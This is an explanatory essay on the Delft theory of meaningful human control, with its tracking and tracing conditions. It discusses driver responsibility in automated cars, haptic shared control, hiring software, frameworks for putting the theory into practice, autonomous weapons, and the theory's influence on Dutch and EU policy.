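Ability includes the skill, information, tools and time that someone needs to act well. Authority is the degree to which the system lets them exercise control. Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task over which they have no authority. Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, so the inequality signs only show which should not exceed which. A later sentence, in both the preprint and the journal version, reverses the first inequality, so that authority is never smaller than ability. This must be a mistake, because it would require designers to give control to everyone able to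 exercise it.

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second, and sounds its alarm three seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, which is then 83 metres away. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 48 metres. That leaves 35 metres, so the driver must be braking within about 1.3 seconds of the alarm. In that time she has to look up, find the obstacle, understand what is happening and move her foot. An attentive driver might just manage it. A driver whose mind has wandered still has full authority to brake, because the pedal works, but she is hardly able to do so in time.

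An alarm eight seconds ahead would give her more than six seconds before she had to brake, but the car would have to recognise the obstacle from 220 metres away. So the ordering can lead to a fairly definite engineering requirement. If the sensors cannot meet it, the designers have to lower the speed, keep the driver more involved, or stop holding her responsible for this kind of failure.

This check is needed because the moral domain can itself assign the driver too much responsibility. In the 2023 interview with TU Delft, Abbink explained the idea with a car that drives itself on the motorway until a motorcyclist suddenly crosses in front and the human has to take over. It is clear that the driver must act, but she may have no realistic chance of doing so, in which case she is not responsible by Abbink's own standard.

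The ordering also applies to hiring. A manager who approves the software's list without assessing any candidates has the authority to control the selection but not the ability. An employer who receives the scores only after the selection has ended has neither the time nor the information to control it.

### Do people blame drivers who could not intervene?

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public follows this ordering. They recruited 250 licensed drivers for an online study and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car has been driving itself for a long time when it meets an unknown situation and tells her to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one story she is paying full attention, and in the other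 four she is looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants used 100-point scales to rate Robyn's awareness of the situation, her ability to take control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer each were. They recognised that distraction made her less aware and less able to act, but they blamed her more when she was distracted than when she was attentive. Whether she had chosen the distraction or her mind had wandered made no significant difference. The researchers estimated that participants gave the car about 65 points less responsibility than Robyn, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

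Beckers and colleagues call this a culpability gap. They stretch the term, because people do blame someone here, though perhaps they shouldn't. Many participants reasoned that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known that it could fail. This is close to the argument for blaming a drunk driver, on which tracing is based. The argument seems good when a driver reads the news for several minutes, but it is much weaker when a driver's mind wanders, since even trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

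The study has limits. Participants knew the stories were hypothetical, and 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a partly automated car. The published wording of the long daydream also says it lasted "a few seconds", so the comparison between short and long distractions may be unreliable. Abbink later told TU Delft that people hold the driver responsible even when they know this is unreasonable. The results don't show that people know this, because the researchers did not tell participants what is known about how hard it is to supervise automation. It is still unclear whether that information would change their minds.

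### Haptic shared control

One way to preserve a driver's ability is never to take her out of the task. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a design in which person and machine both apply forces to the same control, whose position still steers the vehicle directly. The controller calculates the best steering angle and pulls the wheel towards it as a spring would. In the simplest case, the pull is

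*T* = *K*(*x*<sub>opt</sub> − *x*)

where *x* is the wheel's current angle, *x*<sub>opt</sub> is the angle the controller has calculated, and *K* is the stiffness of the virtual spring. The stiffness determines how much authority the machine has. At zero, the driver steers alone. If it is so high that she cannot overpower the wheel, the car steers itself. In between, she can relax and follow the pull or tense her arms and resist it, and either way she feels what the controller is doing. The stiffness can also rise smoothly as danger increases, for example as the car drifts towards the edge of its lane.

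Early experiments were promising. Abbink and colleagues report that Griffiths and Gillespie's system improved lane-following by at least 30 per cent and reduced drivers' need to look at the road by about 29 per cent. In a later experiment, 42 people of varying age and experience steered through curves in a fixed-base simulator. With haptic support they reversed the wheel 16 per cent less often than when they drove manually, and their peak sideways error was 11 per cent smaller.

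But the controller helps only when it steers where the driver wants to go. When Griffiths and Gillespie put objects in the middle of the lane, their guidance kept pulling drivers back towards the centre, and drivers hit more objects than they did without it. For emergencies, a Delft team made the wheel *less* stiff around the angle that led straight to an obstacle, so that drivers could swerve more easily to whichever side they chose. In the simulator, drivers crashed less often and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than with an ordinary wheel, which would save almost three metres in the earlier example.

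Drivers still sometimes steered against the system. Later work at Delft suggests that designers can reduce this conflict without weakening the support. In the simulator experiment in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, a stronger signal that helps the driver steer into upcoming curves cut conflicting forces by 70 per cent and steering effort by 81 per cent, and drivers accepted it more readily.

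In 2011, there was little evidence about the long-term effects of haptic control. Abbink and colleagues expected it to help drivers keep their skills and notice errors, but acknowledged that nobody had shown this. Most experiments compared it with manual driving instead of full automation, and assumed that the controller made no mistakes. De Winter and Dodou warned that when continuous guidance fails, drivers might have the same problems as with other automation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that people sometimes speed when they have steering assistance, which may use up the safety margin.

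Haptic control also poses a commercial difficulty, because it only works while the driver is holding the wheel. The driver in AiTech's own case may take her hands off it, so manufacturers would have to sell a different car that gives her less rest. Haptic control has no obvious equivalent in hiring either, because a personnel manager and a scoring program don't act on the same thing at the same time.

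### Links from actions to people

The fourth property requires links in two directions. The *forward link* means that anyone making a morally important decision about a system's design or use is aware of their responsibility. The *backward link* means that others can readily identify the human decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions. Organisations therefore have to record those decisions.

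Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may demand more than the 2018 tracing condition, which required only one person in a position to understand. The new property requires everyone who makes such decisions to be actually aware, and it requires a record that others can inspect. Without that record, tracing would be lost even if all of them acted responsibly. By calling the property necessary, the team has in effect revised the theory it set out to apply. The revision seems justified for large organisations, where people harmed by the system would get little help from an understanding that nobody can locate.

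For a rejected applicant, the backward link would run from her rejection to the pass mark, which the employer set, and to her score, which depends on the developers' decision to train the software on appraisals. From the appraisals, it would run to the managers who wrote them. Those managers may not have known that their comments would affect strangers' applications, in which case the forward link was already broken. Explaining how a score relates to what competence means in the particular job would help the employer and applicants notice such problems. So would a values hierarchy of the kind Aizenberg and van den Hoven use, because it records the reason for each design choice.

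These links are harder to maintain in systems with more people and components. Abbink accepted this in the interview with TU Delft, and said that the "at least one person" at the end of a link is in practice often a group or an organisation. He added that if the people involved are unaware of their responsibility, the system is no longer under meaningful control, and nobody should present it to users as if it were.

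### When the reasons do not favour one option

All this assumes that a system can respond correctly once people have identified the right reasons. Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons may not favour any one option. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not equally good in the way that would make it reasonable to toss a coin. More information or computing power would not help, because there may be no common unit in which to weigh the reasons.

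Kozlovski gives choosing a job candidate as an example of a high-stakes decision where this can happen. Suppose one applicant has long experience and another has unusual promise, and neither is the better choice overall. Tracking requires the software to respond to the balance of reasons, but here that balance doesn't determine which applicant to choose. A moral operational design domain can exclude improper reasons, such as an applicant's ethnicity, but it still includes both experience and promise.

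Tracing is also difficult. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects a woman on the advice of accredited software without knowing that it is biased against Black women. Herbert can't explain the recommendation, and it would be unfair to blame him for it. The usual remedy, software that explains its recommendations, is not enough. If Herbert learns that the software ranked an applicant higher because of her experience, he still doesn't know why experience should count for more than promise, so he can't justify the choice to the rejected applicant.

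The four properties address a related problem, which is conflict between stakeholders' reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect such conflict and recommend an inclusive process for defining the domain, with people deciding what to do where its boundaries are unclear. This helps when people disagree, but Kozlovski's difficulty can arise even when only one, well-informed person is involved.

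Kozlovski's objection is strongest against systems that must always name a winner. The video software does something like this by giving every applicant a number. If one applicant scores 71, another scores 69 and the pass mark is 70, the employer sees a clear result where there may be none. Designers could instead have the software refer both applicants to a person whenever the reasons don't determine which is better. Kozlovski notes that this could make software much less useful if such cases are common, and he believes they are. Designers could also choose one precise meaning of "best" in advance, or let a person commit to an option and so give herself a reason for it, but he leaves both approaches to future research.

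The objection is less damaging to accountability. Kozlovski allows that knowing someone did not act on clearly bad reasons may be enough to decide whether they are to blame. A hiring system could meet that standard without identifying the best candidate.

### From properties to working designs

The four properties therefore only partly resolve the original complaint about design guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that the properties do not immediately translate into concrete guidelines, and that each application needs its own metrics and algorithms. They also do not say how much of each property is enough.

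In December 2023, Abbink told TU Delft that researchers, at Delft and elsewhere, had "not yet got around to" translating the properties into practical system design. He wanted experiments that change the technology, the manual work or the organisation and measure how people's experience of responsibility changes. Such experiments would be useful, but they would also need to measure how much control people have. The participants who blamed Robyn show that people's sense of who is responsible can differ from what the person could have done, so a design might make users feel responsible without giving them more control.

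In 2025, Calvert published a framework for putting meaningful human control into practice, and Kozlovski called for case studies of how underdetermined choices affect real systems. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) found broad agreement that such control is desirable, but no consensus on how to apply it.

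## What difference has the work made to debates on vehicles and weapons?

The Delft account began with weapons, but most of the effort to apply it has gone into cars. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven connected the two at the end of their 2018 paper, arguing that transport accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

### Changing the road and the driver

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that people can gain control of a car without changing the car itself. Tracking depends on how a system responds to the situations it meets, so one way to improve it is to change those situations. A car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road with separate lanes, where it never meets them. Tracing depends on the people involved, so institutions would need evidence of whether drivers are able and motivated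 to do what the rules expect of them. They could then fill any gaps with new forms of training and licensing.

The same car can therefore be under control on a motorway and out of control in a shopping street. Separate lanes help little in the street, where people cross wherever they like. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) discuss this harder case in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, starting from three strategies that Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had described. Automated cars could imitate human drivers, people could behave more like machines (with speed limiters, for example), or cars could hand control back to the driver in difficult places.

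Each strategy has a drawback. A car that speeds because everyone else does is easier to predict, but its programmers have then relaxed a traffic law without the authority to do so. Handing back control works only if the driver is ready for it. Mecacci and colleagues propose asking who should control each part of the traffic system and mixing the strategies accordingly. They also warn that pedestrians may learn that automated cars always stop, and deliberately step out in front of them. Better driver training would not prevent this, which is a good reason to treat the whole street as the system.

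### The automated driving project

A separate Delft project, "Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems", began in 2017, a year before AiTech, and ran until 2021. The Dutch research council, NWO, paid for at least part of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci supplied the philosophy, Bart van Arem and Simeon Calvert the traffic engineering, and Marjan Hagenzieker and Daniel Heikoop the research on driver behaviour. The other participants included the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW), the driver licensing agency (CBR), the infrastructure ministry, Toyota and DAF Trucks, according to *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, a job notice from SWOV, a participating institute. TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems* lists the case studies as cars that either a person or a computer can drive, remotely controlled pods, and platoons of trucks.

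Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, bring the results together. For tracking, the team used the scale of proximal and distal reasons. For tracing, it devised an "evaluation cascade", which works as follows:

1. Assessors rate everyone involved on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for four things: operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of their own moral responsibility for it.
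2. For each of the four, the assessors keep the highest score that anyone achieves.
3. They then go down the list, carrying the lowest score so far, so the final result equals the weakest of the four.

A car with both a human and a computer driver scored 5 and 4 on the first two items and 2 on each of the others, so its overall score was 2 out of 5. It was easy to say who operated the car, but much harder to find someone who understood both what it might do and what they would be held responsible for.

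The cascade reveals this weakness but could miss another. Suppose an engineer understands the car perfectly (5) but thinks accidents are the driver's responsibility (1), while the driver accepts responsibility (5) but has little idea what the car can do (1). The assessors would keep the engineer's 5 for understanding and the driver's 5 for responsibility, and the car would pass. Yet the 2018 paper treats this divided understanding as a responsibility gap. The assessors could avoid the problem by taking each person's lower score and then choosing the highest of those, which here would be 1.

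Heikoop's part of the project compared the tasks that automation leaves to drivers with the skills drivers have. The mismatch was worst around level 3 of the car industry's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 3 the car does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, but the human must take over when the car signals.

The 2018 paper recommended more driver training, but the 11 Dutch driving examiners the team consulted were doubtful. They complained that nobody took responsibility for making sure that drivers understood the assistance functions in their cars. They also advised against making the supervision of automation a key task for drivers or a part of driver training, because it would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has. A focus group of 11 cannot settle the question, but examiners know what driving tests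 can achieve. If they are right, a licence for supervising automated cars would require a skill that many drivers cannot acquire, and designers would do better to remove the task.

Other results are more preliminary. The pandemic prevented a large simulator study of how personality affects driving with automation, so the researchers ran two one-person studies to test the set-up instead. Calvert and Mecacci modelled an automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist on an urban road, with safety and punctuality as the human reasons it should respond to. They left out reasons they could not yet express mathematically, such as how society's values affect how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that most applications were desk research or simulations, with little feedback from real roads.

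A later white paper, *Automated Vehicles* by Calvert, Johnsen and George, addresses regulators and manufacturers more directly. It is adapted from a chapter they wrote for the 2024 Handbook. They consider it unsustainable to hold the driver responsible in every case, since automation is meant to let people eventually read the newspaper on the way. Instead, they trace human reasons through the vehicle and the infrastructure. If a car's sensors work badly at dusk, its makers can restrict it to daylight, and the law can forbid its use at other times. If double-parked cars block the road and the automated car will not cross a solid white line, a traffic control centre can give it permission.

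Calvert and colleagues suggest that governments could require each manufacturer and road authority to write an action plan showing how its work takes account of meaningful human control. After an accident, investigators could use the plan to find out what went wrong.

### Calvert's principles and framework

By 2025 there were several such frameworks, mostly for cars or weapons, and they were drifting apart. Calvert tried to extract what they had in common. He reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related ideas, such as AI whose decisions people can contest, and consulted six experts about which ideas to include. He arrived at nine principles:

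- Distinguish people close to the system's operation from those further away, such as regulators.
- Satisfy the tracing condition.
- Satisfy the tracking condition.
- Consider the whole system, including its subsystems and their interactions.
- Use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate existing ones.
- Keep improving the system and its users, through experience and through deliberate changes from outside.
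- Involve a broad range of stakeholders.
- Make clear how person and machine share or divide control.
- Build in redundancy, so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

The last principle, redundancy, is a sensible addition to the Delft theory, which Calvert says does not currently include it. It is needed because a car that responds to all the right reasons and has a well-informed driver can still kill someone if its only forward sensor fails.

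The framework has three layers. The inner layer contains the technology, its user and perhaps a remote supervisor. The middle layer contains designers, manufacturers, those who train users, and the physical surroundings. The outer layer contains government, regulators and society. A team applying the framework first identifies the subsystems, then works out who can control the technology directly, who can influence it from a distance, how the chain of control reaches a capable person, and where human reasons enter the design.

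Calvert sketches how this might work for software that helps doctors make diagnoses. The hospital would have to decide whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier holds final responsibility. A physician would approve each diagnosis before treatment, and the software would alert the physician when its confidence was low.

Calvert believes his paper deals with the old complaint that meaningful human control is too unclear to apply. That seems too optimistic, because two of his nine principles are the tracking and tracing conditions themselves, and he places the technical design needed for tracking outside the paper's scope. The framework is useful as a checklist of whom to involve and what to ask them, but it includes no standard for how well a diagnostic program must track a physician's reasons before a hospital may use it.

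More recent work at Delft deals directly with tracking. Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), which Calvert co-supervised, starts with interviews in which experts explain what should matter when, for example, a car is stuck behind a cyclist. Suryana then adds a layer of software to an existing motion planner, so engineers do not have to build a new controller. This layer scores the paths the car could take against the reasons of the people involved.

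The thesis also tests how far researchers can measure control. In simulator experiments, data on driving behaviour gave some information about tracking in particular encounters, but behaviour alone could not establish tracing. Two drivers may brake at the same moment even if only one of them understands that she would be to blame for a crash. One of the propositions that Suryana offered for debate at the defence holds that operators will only keep feeling responsible if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is true, the person reading the newspaper will not feel responsible, and someone else will have to take responsibility.

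### Weapons: between Asaro and Roorda

In the debate on weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the robots of 2018 could not follow the reasoning that international law requires about necessity, proportionality and legitimate targets. The robots would also have had to distinguish ordinary civilians from those who seemed to have joined an armed resistance. A robot that could start an attack unsupervised in such an environment would fail the tracking condition. It is harder to say what kind of human involvement would be enough.

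Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. On their account, a person can have control without being close to the effect in space or time. Closeness also does not guarantee control, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on takes a near-time decision without having meaningful control.

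Roorda takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are culpable. Either way, Roorda considers the weapon to be under control, even if no operator takes part in the attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of this, including the idea that rules and official roles help to make people responsible. But they object that Roorda assumes existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, on what a general would have to assess before deployment. This includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately, and whether the enemy could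 take it over. A general who is required to consider all this may still be unable to. People who rely on computers for their decisions may also feel less responsible for the results.

The two test cases used earlier to illustrate tracking and tracing show where the Delft position differs from Roorda's. In one, a commander knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack and is culpable, as Roorda would say. In the other, the programmers know the weapon's limits but the commanders overestimate it, and everybody might follow the procedure and still leave a responsibility gap. Asaro's rule would not close this gap either, since an operator with the same poor training would approve each attack on the same mistaken assumptions. This failure, which neither of the simpler rules addresses, is probably the best argument for the Delft position.

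The Delft position is also less restrictive than many campaigners would like. Some opponents, including the Holy See, consider it wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, however capable it is. The Delft account does not support this objection. It leaves open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons could one day be under meaningful human control, if technology and institutions improve and the weapons' use is suitably limited.

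### Does a person have to make the decision?

An objection to the tracking condition is that a machine could respond to human moral reasons so reliably that no person had any part in a particular decision. It seems strange to call this *human* control, since the machine would only be deciding as a good person might.

However well a machine responds to reasons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also requires that someone involved in designing or using the machine understand it and accept responsibility for it. This person may be a designer who knows nothing about the place where the weapon is used. Tracing therefore ensures that someone is answerable for an attack but not that anyone decided on it, which is the main concern of people who think a human must make each decision to kill.

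As Calvert reports, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person prevents a malfunction from causing harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone the law can hold responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person makes sure that humans make the decisions about other people's lives. The first two roles fit the Delft account fairly well, since a person who understands a system and feels responsible for it is well placed to stop it and to answer for it. The third demands more than the Delft account does, because a system can satisfy tracking and tracing even if humans don't make those decisions.

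Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow different levels of supervision for different weapons. They distinguish "boxed" autonomy, in which a person sets the system's limits in advance, from "supervised" autonomy, in which people watch it throughout and can intervene, and "denied" autonomy, in which a person controls every critical event. In later work they propose if-then rules for choosing the level of human involvement. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will carry out its task, and the "then" part states what a human must do.

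Under boxed autonomy, a weapon operates on its own within limits set in advance, much as a self-driving car may be restricted to daylight. This could preserve control in the Delft sense without live oversight, provided that whoever sets the limits understands the weapon and the situation within those limits stays as they expected. Those conditions are plausible for a system that shoots down missiles over open sea for an hour, but much less so in a town, where a school may fill with refugees after the commander has set the limits. Advance limits can therefore replace live oversight only where morally relevant facts change slowly, or where the system can detect the change and stop.

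The military expert Merel Ekelhof, whom Calvert also discusses, comes closer to the Delft view. She notes that control in the armed forces is already distributed among many people, most of whom have no direct link to the weapon. Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum built on a similar idea in 2021. Their oversight framework covers technology, its interaction with people, and governance before, during and after deployment. Oversight after deployment matters because an investigation can reveal that the limits were wrong, even when nobody could have known at the time.

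### Has the work influenced policy?

An announcement of the Centre's opening in October 2024, on the website of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, says that Delft's initiatives have "influenced key policy documents by Dutch and EU authorities", but it does not name the documents. A policy document that cited the Delft account and adopted its two conditions would be good evidence of influence. A Delft researcher's help in writing a document would be weaker evidence, and use of the phrase "meaningful human control" would prove very little, because the phrase is older than the Delft account.

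The claim that the work has influenced debate is most plausible for vehicles. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that their project helped stakeholders apply its findings in a European Commission expert group on driverless mobility, United Nations work on harmonising vehicle regulations, and Dutch legislation on experiments with self-driving vehicles. Santoni de Sio was one of 14 authors of the expert group's 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles. He could therefore have brought in Delft's ideas, but his authorship does not show which recommendations came from him. Mecacci and colleagues mention the report because it makes a point similar to their own about whether cars can judge when to break a traffic rule.

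Santoni de Sio and colleagues identify no provision in the UN regulations or the Dutch legislation that changed because of their work. They did have access to relevant officials, since the vehicle authority and the ministry took part in the project. TU Delft's *Dissemination* also records a presentation at the vehicle authority in December 2018 and a lecture at the European Parliament a year later. The work probably influenced Dutch officials to some extent. But researchers were still urging regulators to act in 2025. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, a paper from that year based on a workshop, called for continuous assessment of drivers and vehicles and for safety certificates that change over time. This suggests that regulators had not adopted the approach very thoroughly.

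Van den Hoven is another link to Brussels. Both HCSS and TU Delft's *Maatschappelijke Impact & Publieke Bijdragen*, a list of the philosophers' public roles, describe him as a permanent member of the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. The Group issued a statement on AI in 2018, the year the Delft account of meaningful human control appeared. His membership makes an exchange of ideas plausible but does not prove that the Group adopted tracking and tracing. Calvert argues that the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 agree with meaningful human control, but this agreement does not show that the rules derive from it.

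The case that Delft's work has made a difference is weakest for weapons. AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law, were using the phrase "meaningful human control" more than two years before Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their theory. The two bodies published a report subtitled *The Need for Meaningful Human Control* in October 2015, as the Dutch government (2022) noted in its response to their later report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021). The later report's section on "operationalising" meaningful human control sounds like Delft's programme, but the phrase alone doesn't show that Delft influenced it.

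Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons were also using the phrase "meaningful human control" by then. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a Human Rights Watch overview in which Croatia raises the possibility of prohibiting weapons that operate "without meaningful human control". The phrase in a UN text would therefore be a sign of Delft's influence only if the text also required something like tracking or tracing. The theory has not removed the practical obstacles in this field either. In 2025 Calvert still described efforts to put meaningful human control into practice in defence as frustrated by a lack of progress.
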